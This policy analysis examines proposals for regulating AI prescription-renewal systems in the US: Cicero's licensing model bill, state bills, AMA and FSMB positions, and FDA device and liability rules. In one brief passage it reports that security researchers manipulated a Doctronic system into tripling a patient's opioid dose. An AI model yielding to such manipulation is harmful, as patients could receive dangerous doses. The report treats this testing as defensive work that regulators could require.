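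The most detailed plan comes from the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Version 2.0 of its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), appeared in August. The bill would create a new type of health care provider, defined as a "corporate or legal entity" with a state licence to offer clinical services through AI.

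Cicero argues that the FDA regulates products while states regulate the practice of medicine, so states should license the service without regulating the code. Its earlier memo, *Unleashing Clinical AI*, promised start-ups a route to patients "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances". But a state cannot remove federal authority over software by calling it a service, and the model act does not authorise anything that federal law expressly prohibits.

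Cicero also argues that patients will use AI whatever legislators do. Its summary of the act contrasts a licensed, insured service with consumer apps that have no clinical oversight. Licensing would also help with payment. AI services without a licence often have to charge patients directly, as Doctronic does. Under the act, insurers could not refuse to cover a medically necessary service solely because a licensed AI provider delivered it.

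#### Classes and levels of autonomy

Each licence has a class and a level of autonomy. Class A is for clinical services that rely on state authority, and Class B is for those that rely on FDA clearance or approval. Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring that do not involve diagnosis.

The level of autonomy determines whether the company can prescribe:

| Level | What the AI does | When the company needs a licence | Power to prescribe |
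|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Gives information or advice, or provides some preventive care | Never, but it can apply for one | No |
| L1 | Advises on critical or urgent conditions | When the advice replaces a clinician's independent judgment | No |
| L2 | Acts under a clinician who can intervene | Always, except for preventive care without orders for drugs, tests or devices | Yes, except controlled drugs |
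| L3 | Acts without a clinician supervising each case | Always | Yes, except controlled drugs |

An autonomous AI prescriber would need level L3. Doctronic's service would probably fall under L2 while physicians approve each renewal, and under L3 once they stop.

#### Applying for a licence

The applicant must have malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, and the act suggests coverage of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. The applicant must also post a bond of at least $50,000 and submit a plan for winding down the service. Anyone who owns 10% or more of the company must undergo a criminal background check.

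The company names a responsible official, who receives legal notices and certifies its reports but does not have to be a clinician. For L2 and L3 services, it also names a physician as medical director.

The director of the state's licensing division has 30 days to check whether the application is complete and another 90 days to decide. A research ethics review can add 30 days. If the director misses the deadline, the company automatically receives a provisional licence once its responsible official swears, under penalty of perjury, that it meets the minimum insurance, safety and reporting requirements.

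The automatic licence lasts for 90 days or until the director decides, whichever comes first. Even with that limit, a company could start treating patients before any official had judged its safety evidence. The act does not specify what happens if the 90 days pass without a decision.

#### The provisional licence

New companies normally spend at least two years on a provisional licence. During that time the director can restrict where they operate, how many patients they treat and which conditions they handle. The director can also require physicians to review a set number of cases first, as Utah did.

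The limits on location and patient numbers do not apply to consenting patients whom a physician certifies as having a high need. These include people who live in an area short of health professionals, have several chronic conditions or cannot see a suitable clinician in reasonable time. Many people who take long-term medicines would qualify, so a cap on patients might do little to limit a renewal service. Any requirement for physician review would still apply to these patients.

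To obtain a full licence, the company must show that its service performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human clinician. It can apply for the full licence early if its results are clearly good enough. Once fully licensed, it files a performance report each year, and the director can suspend the licence if the results worsen.

The act contains little about updates, even though the framework is meant to suit changing software. The company may offer only services that fit the specifications, training data and intended use it submitted to the director. A new model would presumably require a new submission, but the act sets out no procedure for one.

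A full licence would also make it easier for a company to expand into other states. A state with the same law must generally license a company, without a new provisional period, if it has an unrestricted licence for a similar service in another state. The state can refuse if the other state's rules are materially less protective, or if the company faces discipline or wants a broader scope.

#### Who can tighten the rules

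The governor appoints a nine-member advisory board and can dismiss any member at any time. Four members are licensed health professionals, one represents the public, and the other four have expertise in fields such as AI, ethics, health administration or patient safety. The director makes the individual licensing decisions.

The director needs approval from two-thirds of the board for any general rule or benchmark that materially narrows what AI providers can do or makes it harder to enter the market. The director must also produce substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy.

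Two-thirds of nine is six votes, so a restriction could fail even if the four health professionals and the public member all supported it. If several companies' systems renewed baclofen for patients with failing kidneys, the director could restrict each company's licence without a vote, but would probably need six votes to make every AI provider require a recent kidney test.

Cicero wants the two-thirds requirement to stop clinicians from using regulation to shut out competitors. That is a risk whenever a profession helps regulate its rivals. But loosening a rule doesn't require a two-thirds majority, so the act protects companies from overly strict rules more than it protects patients from overly lax ones. In *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), the physician Azra Bihorac similarly argues that several of the act's provisions plainly serve the economic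 interests of AI companies.

#### Discipline and jurisdiction

The director can investigate complaints, demand records and audit companies. The penalties include reprimands, fines, probation, restrictions, suspension and revocation, and a company can challenge them in court. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has no comparable range of penalties.

Companies must also keep a record of each version of their software for two years, so that auditors can replay the logic behind a decision. But they do not have to record components they cannot access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model. If a service is built on such a model, the unrecorded component could be the one that made the decision. Two years is also short, given how long the North Carolina opioid case took.

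Only the director could license or discipline AI providers. Medical boards could still discipline physicians for their own conduct, but could not restrict physicians' lawful use of a licensed AI service. A board that shared the Utah board's doubts could object, but it could not suspend the service or tell physicians to avoid it.

Other provisions waive the corporate practice ban so that companies can hold these licences, and impose a duty of loyalty to the patient. The act also caps some damages during the provisional period and protects the medical director from automatic liability for the AI's decisions.

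Cicero posted version 2.1 on 25 September 2026. Version 2.0 already had the main features that Nonalgorithmic describes, including the two-year provisional licence, the 90-day deadline, the two-thirds vote and the exclusive jurisdiction.

### The Iowa and Idaho bills

Iowa and Idaho considered earlier versions of the act in 2026. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) would have let an 11-member board grant and revoke licences, whereas version 2.0 gives those powers to the director and makes the board advisory. The Iowa bill already included the 90-day deadline and the two-thirds vote.

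Iowa House lawmakers advanced the bill on 24 March, six days after its introduction. Only Cicero's lobbyist spoke in favor, arguing that autonomous AI could help underserved areas, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). A lobbyist for independent physicians objected that a trained human should act as a safety check, especially while the models are so new. The last action listed in BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) is a House Appropriations Committee meeting on 1 April.

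Idaho's version made less progress. The House introduced the bill on 25 March and sent it to the Business Committee, with no further action recorded (Idaho Legislature, *House Bill 945*, 2026). Some of the criticism came from the free-market side. Miller's *House Bill 945* (2026), a review for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, scored the bill −6 because it would create a new board, new fees and new barriers to entering the market. A company could still see the same licence as a fast route to patients.

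Neither bill passed, but a version of the idea appears in the *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft model policy from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). ALEC circulates model bills among state legislators, and its members must vote on a draft before it becomes official policy.

Delaware's House, by contrast, passed a bill that would prohibit the state from licensing AI agents or other nonhuman entities as physicians, nurses or physician assistants. The bill was awaiting a Senate committee when the American College of Surgeons (2026) reported on it.

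### A licence for a company

The main objection to the Cicero act is that it licenses a company, while software decides what to prescribe. A physician's licence, by contrast, binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice, as Nonalgorithmic argues.

In the North Carolina baclofen case, the physician could explain how he had missed the danger, and the board could order suitable training. If an AI system had approved the renewal, the company's responsible official would have to reconstruct the decision from logs, perhaps without access to the underlying model. The official could answer for the company's procedures but might not be able to explain why the system approved that renewal.

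Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, objects to treating AI agents like clinicians. He wrote in September 2026 that an agent is still "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people in a day than any clinician. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) presents his objection as an answer to licensing proposals generally, so it applies to both Bressman's system licence and Cicero's company licence.

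Supporters can reply that a licence can be useful without turning a company into a doctor. Under the Cicero act, a provider–patient relationship exists when a patient reasonably relies on the service, and the company then owes a professional duty and can be sued. Doctronic had tried to avoid that in its original terms of service. Unlike its software, a company can also carry insurance, pay damages and change every copy of the software.

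This reply is convincing about compensation but less so about answerability. Under Bressman's design, the regulator would oversee the decision-maker more directly by testing, restricting and suspending the AI system itself, but a company or clinician would still have to pay for harm and explain what happened. Any workable licence would therefore have to cover at least the system that makes the decisions and an organisation that answers for them.

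Part of the dispute is about the word "licence". The American Medical Association (AMA) used the term in its October 2026 framework for clinical AI, but to mean permission for a system to work in a defined clinical role, "not licensure to practice medicine". This is close to the limited scope that Bressman's group proposed, even though they compare the system to a practitioner.

Utah is considering a draft law, dated 24 November 2026, that would make companies liable as health care providers without licensing them. Anyone who controls an autonomous clinical system would count as a provider and could be sued for malpractice, as Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains. An injured patient could recover full damages from any one controller. The systems could still operate only under a temporary sandbox contract, and no contract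 could waive malpractice liability.

If Utah passes that law, patients there could sue the company as a provider even if its AI had no licence. The case for licensing would then rest on what it adds to the right to sue: tests before the AI enters practice, regular monitoring, and a regulator that can act before a patient is harmed.

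## The case for keeping a licensed human answerable

Opponents of licensing AI want a licensed person to remain responsible for every prescription. They include the AMA, the largest association of US physicians, and a coalition of unions and advocacy groups. Most of them welcome AI as an aid to clinicians, but they object to prescriptions that no clinician has decided on.

Supporters base their case on the scrutiny and duties that come with a licence. A medical board can question a physician about a single prescription renewal, test the physician's knowledge and publish a reprimand for patients and colleagues to read. The physician also owes duties that go beyond any contract, such as using independent judgment and putting the patient's interests first. A court can enforce a company's promise to behave in the same way, but the company's software cannot feel ashamed of a mistake, and no profession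 has admitted it on the condition that it put patients first.

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) helps locate the disagreement by sorting clinical AI into five levels. These range from A0, which only gives information, to A4, which manages care and adapts as it goes. At A2, the AI prepares an action, such as a prescription, and a person must give "explicit, informed, case-specific authorization" before it takes effect. At A3, the AI acts within set limits without that authorization.

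Utah's contract with Doctronic is designed to move from A2 to A3. People who want a licensed human to answer for each decision would stop at A2.

### The Federation's 2024 guidance

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) took this view before any state let AI renew prescriptions. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) reminded boards that they regulate physicians, not tools. Under its guidance, a physician who uses AI is "ultimately responsible" for that use and should answer for any harm.

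The guidance turns this responsibility into a test that a board could apply. A physician who follows an AI's recommendation should be able to give a reason. Without a reason, the decision may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who rejects the recommendation should record why.

Some systems are too complex for anyone to trace how they reached a result. FSMB did not want boards to forbid these systems, because they may still benefit patients. It expected the physician to offer a reasonable interpretation of the output and to explain why following or ignoring it met the standard of care. This rule is demanding for routine renewals, since a physician who clicked "approve" because the software is usually right would not meet it.

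FSMB also wanted boards to look harder at a physician's use of AI as the AI's work came closer to practising medicine, but it warned them not to regulate things outside their authority.

The 2024 guidance assumes that a physician has chosen to use the AI. In the second phase of Utah's pilot, a patient would go to a website and the software would decide, so no licensed clinician would be using the AI. A board following the guidance would have no authority over the software and, because of Utah's waiver, no case against the named prescriber.

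### The letter from 11 organisations

After Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, 11 organisations wrote to FSMB's president. They included the National Health Law Program, the National Association of Social Workers and Physicians for a National Health Program. Their letter, Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, urged the Federation to push boards to oppose such systems until regulators had reviewed their legality and safety. It proposed five principles:

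- A licensed clinician who meaningfully reviews the patient's circumstances should be accountable for every diagnosis, treatment recommendation, prescription and renewal.
- Boards should require documents that show when clinicians intervene, override the AI or reject its output, and should not assume that a named physician is really supervising.
- Companies should tell patients that the AI is software and how far a physician reviews its work, and should avoid marketing that implies a licence.
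- Each interaction should leave a record of the information the AI relied on, what it recommended and how a clinician responded.
- Boards should work with federal regulators where the software may count as a medical device.

The first principle would rule out autonomous AI prescribers, but the others would be useful even in a state that allowed them. For example, Utah already requires Doctronic to log every decision, which satisfies part of the fourth.

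Like Utah's medical board, the signatories regard renewing a prescription as a clinical decision. They also object that much of the published evidence for these systems comes from simulations, companies' own preprints and settings unlike those where patients now use them. Doctronic's study of urgent-care visits, which the company's chief executive co-wrote, is one example.

The letter is weaker on how people handle renewals now, because it does not address the Utah Office's point that human prescribers often renew drugs with little information. The signatories could reply that a board can discipline a careless physician, but having someone answer for errors doesn't show that the human system makes fewer of them.

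### The AMA moves towards earned authority

The AMA had a policy on human involvement before the Utah pilot was debated nationally. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution submitted to the association's section for private practice physicians, reprints it. Under the policy, a "qualified human" should, with few exceptions, be in the loop for medical decisions and able to override the AI. That person should step in earlier in the patient's care as the potential harm increases.

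The policy defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. This excludes nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who also prescribe. The 11 organisations asked only for a "licensed clinician". The AMA represents physicians, and the policy's narrower definition somewhat supports Cicero's complaint that professions use regulation to protect their territory.

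Tyroch's resolution, received in March 2026, would have gone further. It asked the AMA to draft two model laws, one declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and another prohibiting FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the association approved a similar position against AI as an independent prescriber and had its delegates take the issue to the AMA.

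The policy that AMA delegates adopted at their 2026 annual meeting was milder. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the AMA would press for laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous tools to work with the physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". The tools would also need auditable data on safety and efficacy. Delegates also told the AMA to study the licensing of AI that performs clinical functions, which Tyroch had wanted to prevent.

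"Direction" is looser than approval. A treating physician might direct a system to renew a stable patient's blood pressure tablets for a year, as long as the patient's test results stayed within a certain range. The physician would have made a decision about that patient, though not about each renewal. A patient who came to Doctronic without a treating physician would have nobody to give that direction.

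In August the AMA published a broader statement, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It set out physicians' five enduring responsibilities, including preserving trust through human connection and exercising clinical judgment, according to the Digital Medicine Society's *Defining the Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*. Axios reported that the AMA still insisted AI could not replace physicians but accepted that "individual tasks will evolve as technology advances". That left open which tasks a physician could give up.

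The governance framework of October 2026 began to answer that question for AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task without a person overseeing each one. To perform a clinical function, an agent must have evidence behind it and must keep working well, as Vaidya (2026) explains in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, summed up the principle as requiring AI to "earn clinical authority through evidence". The framework's four questions cover what the agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions.

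If a human must decide every case, an AI's results are irrelevant to whether it may act alone. But if an AI can earn authority over a defined function, good enough results could in principle justify letting it renew some drugs without a physician approving each one. Liu and Liu propose basing an AI system's authority on a written safety case for each use, supported by its performance in that setting. They would downgrade or suspend the system when the supporting conditions fail. They stress that greater autonomy is optional and that A1, where the AI only advises, or A2 may remain the right level.

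The AMA still supports human accountability. The framework's authorisation covers a defined role and is explicitly not a licence to practise medicine, and a follow-up document in late October addressed how responsibility should be divided among the parties (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*).

By November the AMA also had a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. An AMA press release said AI can augment physicians, "but don't call it doctor".

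The two positions are compatible, because a hospital can authorise software to do one job without admitting it to the profession, just as it authorises an infusion pump. But reserving the title of physician for humans does little to settle who must explain a bad prescription renewal. If no physician approved the renewal, whoever authorised or supervised the system will answer for it, and that person may never have heard of the patient.

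### Bills that require a professional's judgment

Some legislators want to write the requirement for a licensed human into law. In California, AB 1979 would prohibit hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices from using AI to replace a licensed professional's judgment or to instruct unlicensed staff in work that requires a licence. The Assembly Health Committee passed the bill by 12 votes to 3, according to *AB 1979* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 21 April 2026.

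The privacy committee proposed a different test, requiring a facility to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of a decision support system. This test is easier to apply than a ban on "replacing" judgment, but also easier to satisfy on paper. A clinic could argue that a decision rested on more than the AI's output because a physician had approved it, even if the physician had spent only three seconds on it.

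California's bill is also aimed at how decisions are made in places where clinicians work. A company that renews prescriptions through a website, with no clinic behind it, might fall outside the prohibition, although other licensing laws would still apply to it. Delaware's bill against licensing nonhuman entities instead addresses who may hold a licence.

The California Nurses Association sponsored the state's bill, with support from organised labour and Consumer Watchdog. The California Medical Association, health plans, the state Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet opposed it. Many health professionals who wrote letters opposing the bill still shared its principle, arguing that AI works best when it supports licensed staff.

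### Can a physician check thousands of renewals?

The value of a rule that a human must decide depends on how much attention that person can give each decision. Suppose a careful check of the patient's answers, pharmacy record and latest test results takes two minutes. A service with 10,000 renewals a month would need about 333 hours of review, roughly the full-time work of two physicians, so a small team could do it.

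Cost is the harder problem. A physician who spent two minutes on each renewal could check 30 an hour. At Doctronic's price of $4, those renewals would bring in $120 to cover the physician's pay and the company's other costs. At five minutes each, hourly revenue would fall to $48. A company therefore has a strong reason to want each check to take seconds. The 11 organisations themselves warned that pressure to approve AI outputs quickly, especially where volumes are high, could turn supervision into "rubber-stamp approval".

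Even a reviewer with enough time may follow a machine's wrong advice, a tendency known as automation bias. Mia Bonta, the California bill's author, cited a 2023 study that measured clinicians' diagnostic accuracy with and without AI support. Carefully designed AI slightly improved their accuracy for certain disorders, but accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had support from a systematically biased model.

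The clinicians had done better without the faulty AI, so their knowledge did not fully protect them from its mistakes. Bonta, who is trying to write human judgment into law, nonetheless concluded that having a human in the loop is "not a panacea".

The study does not show how often physicians would miss a bad renewal. Checking whether an existing treatment should continue is a different task from diagnosing a patient, and may be simpler. But a reviewer who sees hundreds of correct renewals in a row may stop looking closely. The result also isn't a reason to remove the physician, since nobody would catch the errors of a biased system working alone. It does weaken the assumption that a physician's approval makes an AI's decision safe.

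Holding a physician answerable for an AI may also be unfair if the physician has no time to review its work properly and would mainly be there to take the blame. The AMA's existing policy, as reprinted by Tyroch, would spare physicians liability for an AI's performance when they had no reason to know of problems with it, and would have developers of autonomous systems accept liability for failures. FSMB's guidance is stricter and holds the physician accountable for any harm from the AI's use.

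### Asking for proof of real review

People who want a human to remain answerable reply that boards can demand evidence of supervision. This is the purpose of the second and fourth principles in the 11 organisations' letter. If a company keeps records of the AI's inputs, its recommendations and the physician's actions, an investigator can check whether the physician really reviewed the recommendations. A board could sample a reviewer's approvals, much as North Carolina's board sampled patient records in the opioid case.

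The choice of records matters because a physician who approved every request without reading it would get a perfect score under the agreement targets in Legion's pilot. A low count of overrides is ambiguous, since it could mean either a careless reviewer or a very good AI. Written reasons would be more informative, but only if the physician wrote them, because software could easily generate a plausible reason for each approval.

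Timestamps and access logs would show whether the physician opened the laboratory results and how long the file stayed on screen. A stronger check would be to place test cases with known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewer caught. That would measure attention directly and give a board something specific to ask about.

Reviewing outcomes would catch errors that both the AI and the physician had missed. A proposal submitted to the AMA (2026) in April called for regular meetings, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review the results of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations, as well as delayed consequences of earlier care. This would suit a hospital, whose staff see the same patients again. But the people running a website that renews a drug for 90 days may never learn what happened unless the patient comes back.

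All of these checks depend on someone asking for the records, and a patient who receives their usual tablets has little reason to complain about how a physician approved them. To prevent rubber-stamping, a board would have to audit reviewers routinely or limit how many renewals each could approve in an hour. A limit of 12 would allow five minutes for each patient, and Doctronic would probably have to charge more than $4.

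## The case for regulating AI prescribers as medical devices

Supporters of device regulation start from the software, whereas those who want to license AI or keep a physician answerable start from the rules for clinicians. An AI prescriber is a product that a company designs, tests, sells and updates. US law already has tools for products that can injure patients, and those tools put the main duties on the manufacturer.

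Some clinicians support this arrangement. In October 2026, provider groups urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. They argued that the companies are best equipped to evaluate these devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The groups have an interest in shifting liability away from their members. But a developer can examine results from every patient who uses a system, not just the few a physician sees.

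### Tools built for products

Most devices of moderate or high risk need FDA review before sale, and some later changes to them need further review. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their marketed devices may have caused, usually within 30 days of learning of them. Manufacturers can recall or correct dangerous devices, and patients can sue over defective ones.

The FDA has already used some of these tools on software that comes close to prescribing. The UpDoc app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rules for changing the dose. The app applies those rules and tells the patient how much to take.

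UpDoc also received advance permission to make six kinds of changes, such as adding newly approved insulins or raising the maximum dose a clinician can set. Each changed version must pass all its automated tests, and the same inputs must always produce the same dose. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has nothing as specific about updates.

Patients talk to UpDoc through a language model, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The FDA's summary does not mention a language model and lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The agency cleared the app in December 2025 because it was similar enough to an existing insulin product. The clearance therefore reveals little about how the FDA would treat a model that itself decides whether a patient should stay on a drug.

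Injury reports also have a weakness, because a hospital that treats a patient for internal bleeding may blame the blood thinner and never learn that software renewed the prescription.

### Is an AI prescriber a device?

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device largely by its purpose. A product, including software without any hardware, can qualify if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.

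A company's claims about its product are therefore important. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes a description of Doctronic's system as one that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process" of a licensed physician. It would be hard to argue that software described this way only does paperwork.

Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the exemption as having four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

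- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional's decisions or makes recommendations to that professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

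The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026, the day Utah announced the Doctronic pilot. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation", but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found no fundamental shift towards deregulation. The FDA made the changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) considered unusual for revisions of this size.

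Under the rule of thumb in Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, software is probably not regulated as a device if it works from routine clinical data, suggests choices without dictating one, and shows its reasoning so that a clinician can check it. The FDA's device policies still apply to software for patients, according to the agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

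In the first phase of the Utah pilot, Doctronic could argue that its system merely supports the physician who reviews each renewal. The strength of that argument would depend partly on how much of the system's reasoning the physician sees. The argument fails once renewals go straight to the pharmacy, because no professional receives a recommendation. Nolla's acne system probably falls outside the exemption even when a physician reviews the case, because it grades the acne from a scan of the patient's face.

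Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen concluded in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026 that Doctronic's system "should probably be considered a device" (excerpted in gutsandgrowth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*). Gerke, a law professor, has said that a device would typically need FDA authorisation even for a pilot. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, agrees that the system meets the definition of a device under FDA guidance. His agreement carries some weight because he would rather license AI than regulate it as a device.

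### Who may authorise the prescription

Even if the FDA cleared an AI prescriber, federal law would still require a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law", a requirement that H.R. 238 would change. A drug dispensed without such a prescription, or refilled without the prescriber's authorisation, counts as misbranded even if its label is accurate. Dispensing it can bring civil or criminal penalties.

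Gerke reads "practitioner" to mean a licensed human, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Paper*. She notes that Congress is considering a bill to include AI in the term. The bill would be unnecessary if the term already covered AI, although its sponsor may only have wanted to remove doubt. Public Citizen considers the question unsettled and thinks Congress or the courts may have to answer it.

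Gerke and her co-authors argue that federal law would override a state's permission for unsupervised AI prescribing. Utah could respond that federal law leaves states to decide who is licensed, but the state never licensed Doctronic's system.

Doctronic might instead rely on the licensed clinician whose name can appear on a renewal. A court would then have to decide whether someone who had no part in a prescription can count as its prescriber. Pharmacies would face some of the risk, because the misbranding rule applies to dispensing. Doctronic marks its renewals as coming from an AI, so a pharmacy could not easily claim it didn't know.

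These arguments matter most after the first phase. A clinician was still authorising every Doctronic request in November 2026, which makes a misbranding case much harder to bring. Whether the system is a device does not depend on that review in the same way, because a system can be a device even when a physician checks its work.

### What the evidence for Utah's pilot left out

Gerke, Parikh and Cohen also doubt that automatic renewal would do enough to keep patients on their drugs. They accept that automated refill programmes have helped people keep taking drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, but patients also stop because of cost, side effects or complicated instructions. The authors consider autonomous renewal unsuitable for drugs that need frequent dose changes, and worry that refills without an end date would remove opportunities to stop drugs a patient no longer needs.

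*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, is more sympathetic. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, argues that many patients struggle to reach a physician and that emailed renewal requests add unpaid work. Many long-term prescriptions also change little. She concludes that the pilot deserves careful analysis rather than outright dismissal.

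Her criticisms concern evidence and accountability. There was little evidence of the system's performance before launch, and Utah had no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own results, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The company's terms also disclaimed liability. Utah has since started an independent evaluation and changed those terms, but neither step provides the evidence missing at launch.

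Mello is also concerned that AI renewals could delay the discovery of new illnesses, because physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. Device testing could easily miss this problem, since the AI system could still make every renewal correctly.

Aaron and Robertson's article in *JAMA* examines the FDA's role in the pilot and its legal, medical and public health implications. Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, later told the Associated Press that companies might profit in the short term by letting the technology "go beyond the evidence". He thought they also risked losing public trust and provoking a backlash, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

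The same article describes a test in which security researchers got a Doctronic system to triple a patient's opioid dose. Utah's pilot excludes opioids, and the live system differs from the one the researchers tested. The Next Web (2026) called that difference reassuring but not conclusive. In a premarket review, regulators could require the company to repeat the attack on the version patients will use.

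### The FDA's response

The FDA has so far held back. An agency spokesperson told the Associated Press in summer 2026 that it had not authorised any AI chatbots. The agency had already cleared UpDoc, but perhaps did not count it as a chatbot because its language model plays no part in dosing. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

On 18 August the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Officials proposed to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious an error would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports one example, in which officials rated software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat as less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

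FDA officials have therefore at least considered that a device might prescribe autonomously. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that they did not settle which functions count as devices. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that they also did not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

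The proposed review borrows from medical training. A developer would first test the finished product on up to ten abilities, including recognising emergencies, resisting manipulation and adjusting doses for kidney function. It would then test the product in more realistic conditions, for example by running it alongside ordinary care without showing anyone its recommendations. Riskier products would need stronger evidence.

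The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, welcomes this because a premarket study covers only one version of a product. For an AI prescriber, though, it could mean finding some faults only after patients have taken the wrong drug. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has been reluctant to do this in practice and may need new powers for some of the monitoring.

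The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the agency's approach to risk but warned that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

Formal policy may take years. The FDA published a discussion paper on earlier kinds of medical AI in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but it didn't issue key guidance until years later. By early December 2026 it had apparently taken no enforcement action against Utah's pilots.

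### Replies from the states and the licensing camp

Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states govern. They have a point, because the FDA does not license physicians or decide which drug a patient should receive. However, a surgical robot is still a device even though the surgeon using it is practising medicine. Federal law protects a practitioner's freedom to use lawfully marketed devices, but it does not exempt a device from regulation because it does a practitioner's work.

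Federal and state rules can therefore apply to the same system. After the UpDoc announcement, McGuireWoods advised developers that they still had to deal with practice-of-medicine rules. An AI prescriber may need both FDA permission as a product and state permission to prescribe.

Supporters of licensing object instead that product approval is slow and based on the model rather than on how people use it. The FDA cleared UpDoc in the same year the company applied, which partly answers the concern about speed. But UpDoc had a close predecessor and needed no clinical study, so an autonomous prescriber based on a language model would probably take longer.

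The August paper partly addresses the complaint about use. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA cited the licensing proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel and would evaluate "the final user-facing device" rather than the underlying model alone. Clinics would still need the local tests that Bergman's group proposed.

Device law is also clearer than the Cicero act about who is responsible when a company builds its service on another firm's model. The company that makes the finished device must show that the whole product is safe. The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information to help with this, but developers may see little reason to. If a developer changed its model without notice, the device maker would have to detect the change itself.

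### Suing over defective software

Product liability could help patients whom malpractice law serves badly, including when no clinician made the decision. Under strict product liability, the patient must show that a defect caused the injury but generally need not prove that the company was careless.

American courts have often treated software as a service or as information, which strict liability usually does not cover. That is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app's design proceed. About a dozen product liability cases over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental health harms are now before one court in San Francisco, according to Steptoe.

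A patient would still have to identify the defect, and many courts ask whether a reasonable, safer design was available. Someone harmed by a Doctronic renewal might argue that a version requiring health records would have been safer. The company could reply that Utah had considered requiring records and decided against it.

FDA approval can also make it harder for patients to sue a device's manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full premarket approval blocks many state-law claims over a device's safety. Manufacturers have much less protection when a device is cleared as similar to an existing one. Sending AI prescribers through the strictest federal review could therefore give patients better evidence of safety but fewer ways to get compensation.

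The European Union has settled more of these liability questions in legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates, and suppliers for defective components, which could include an underlying model. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

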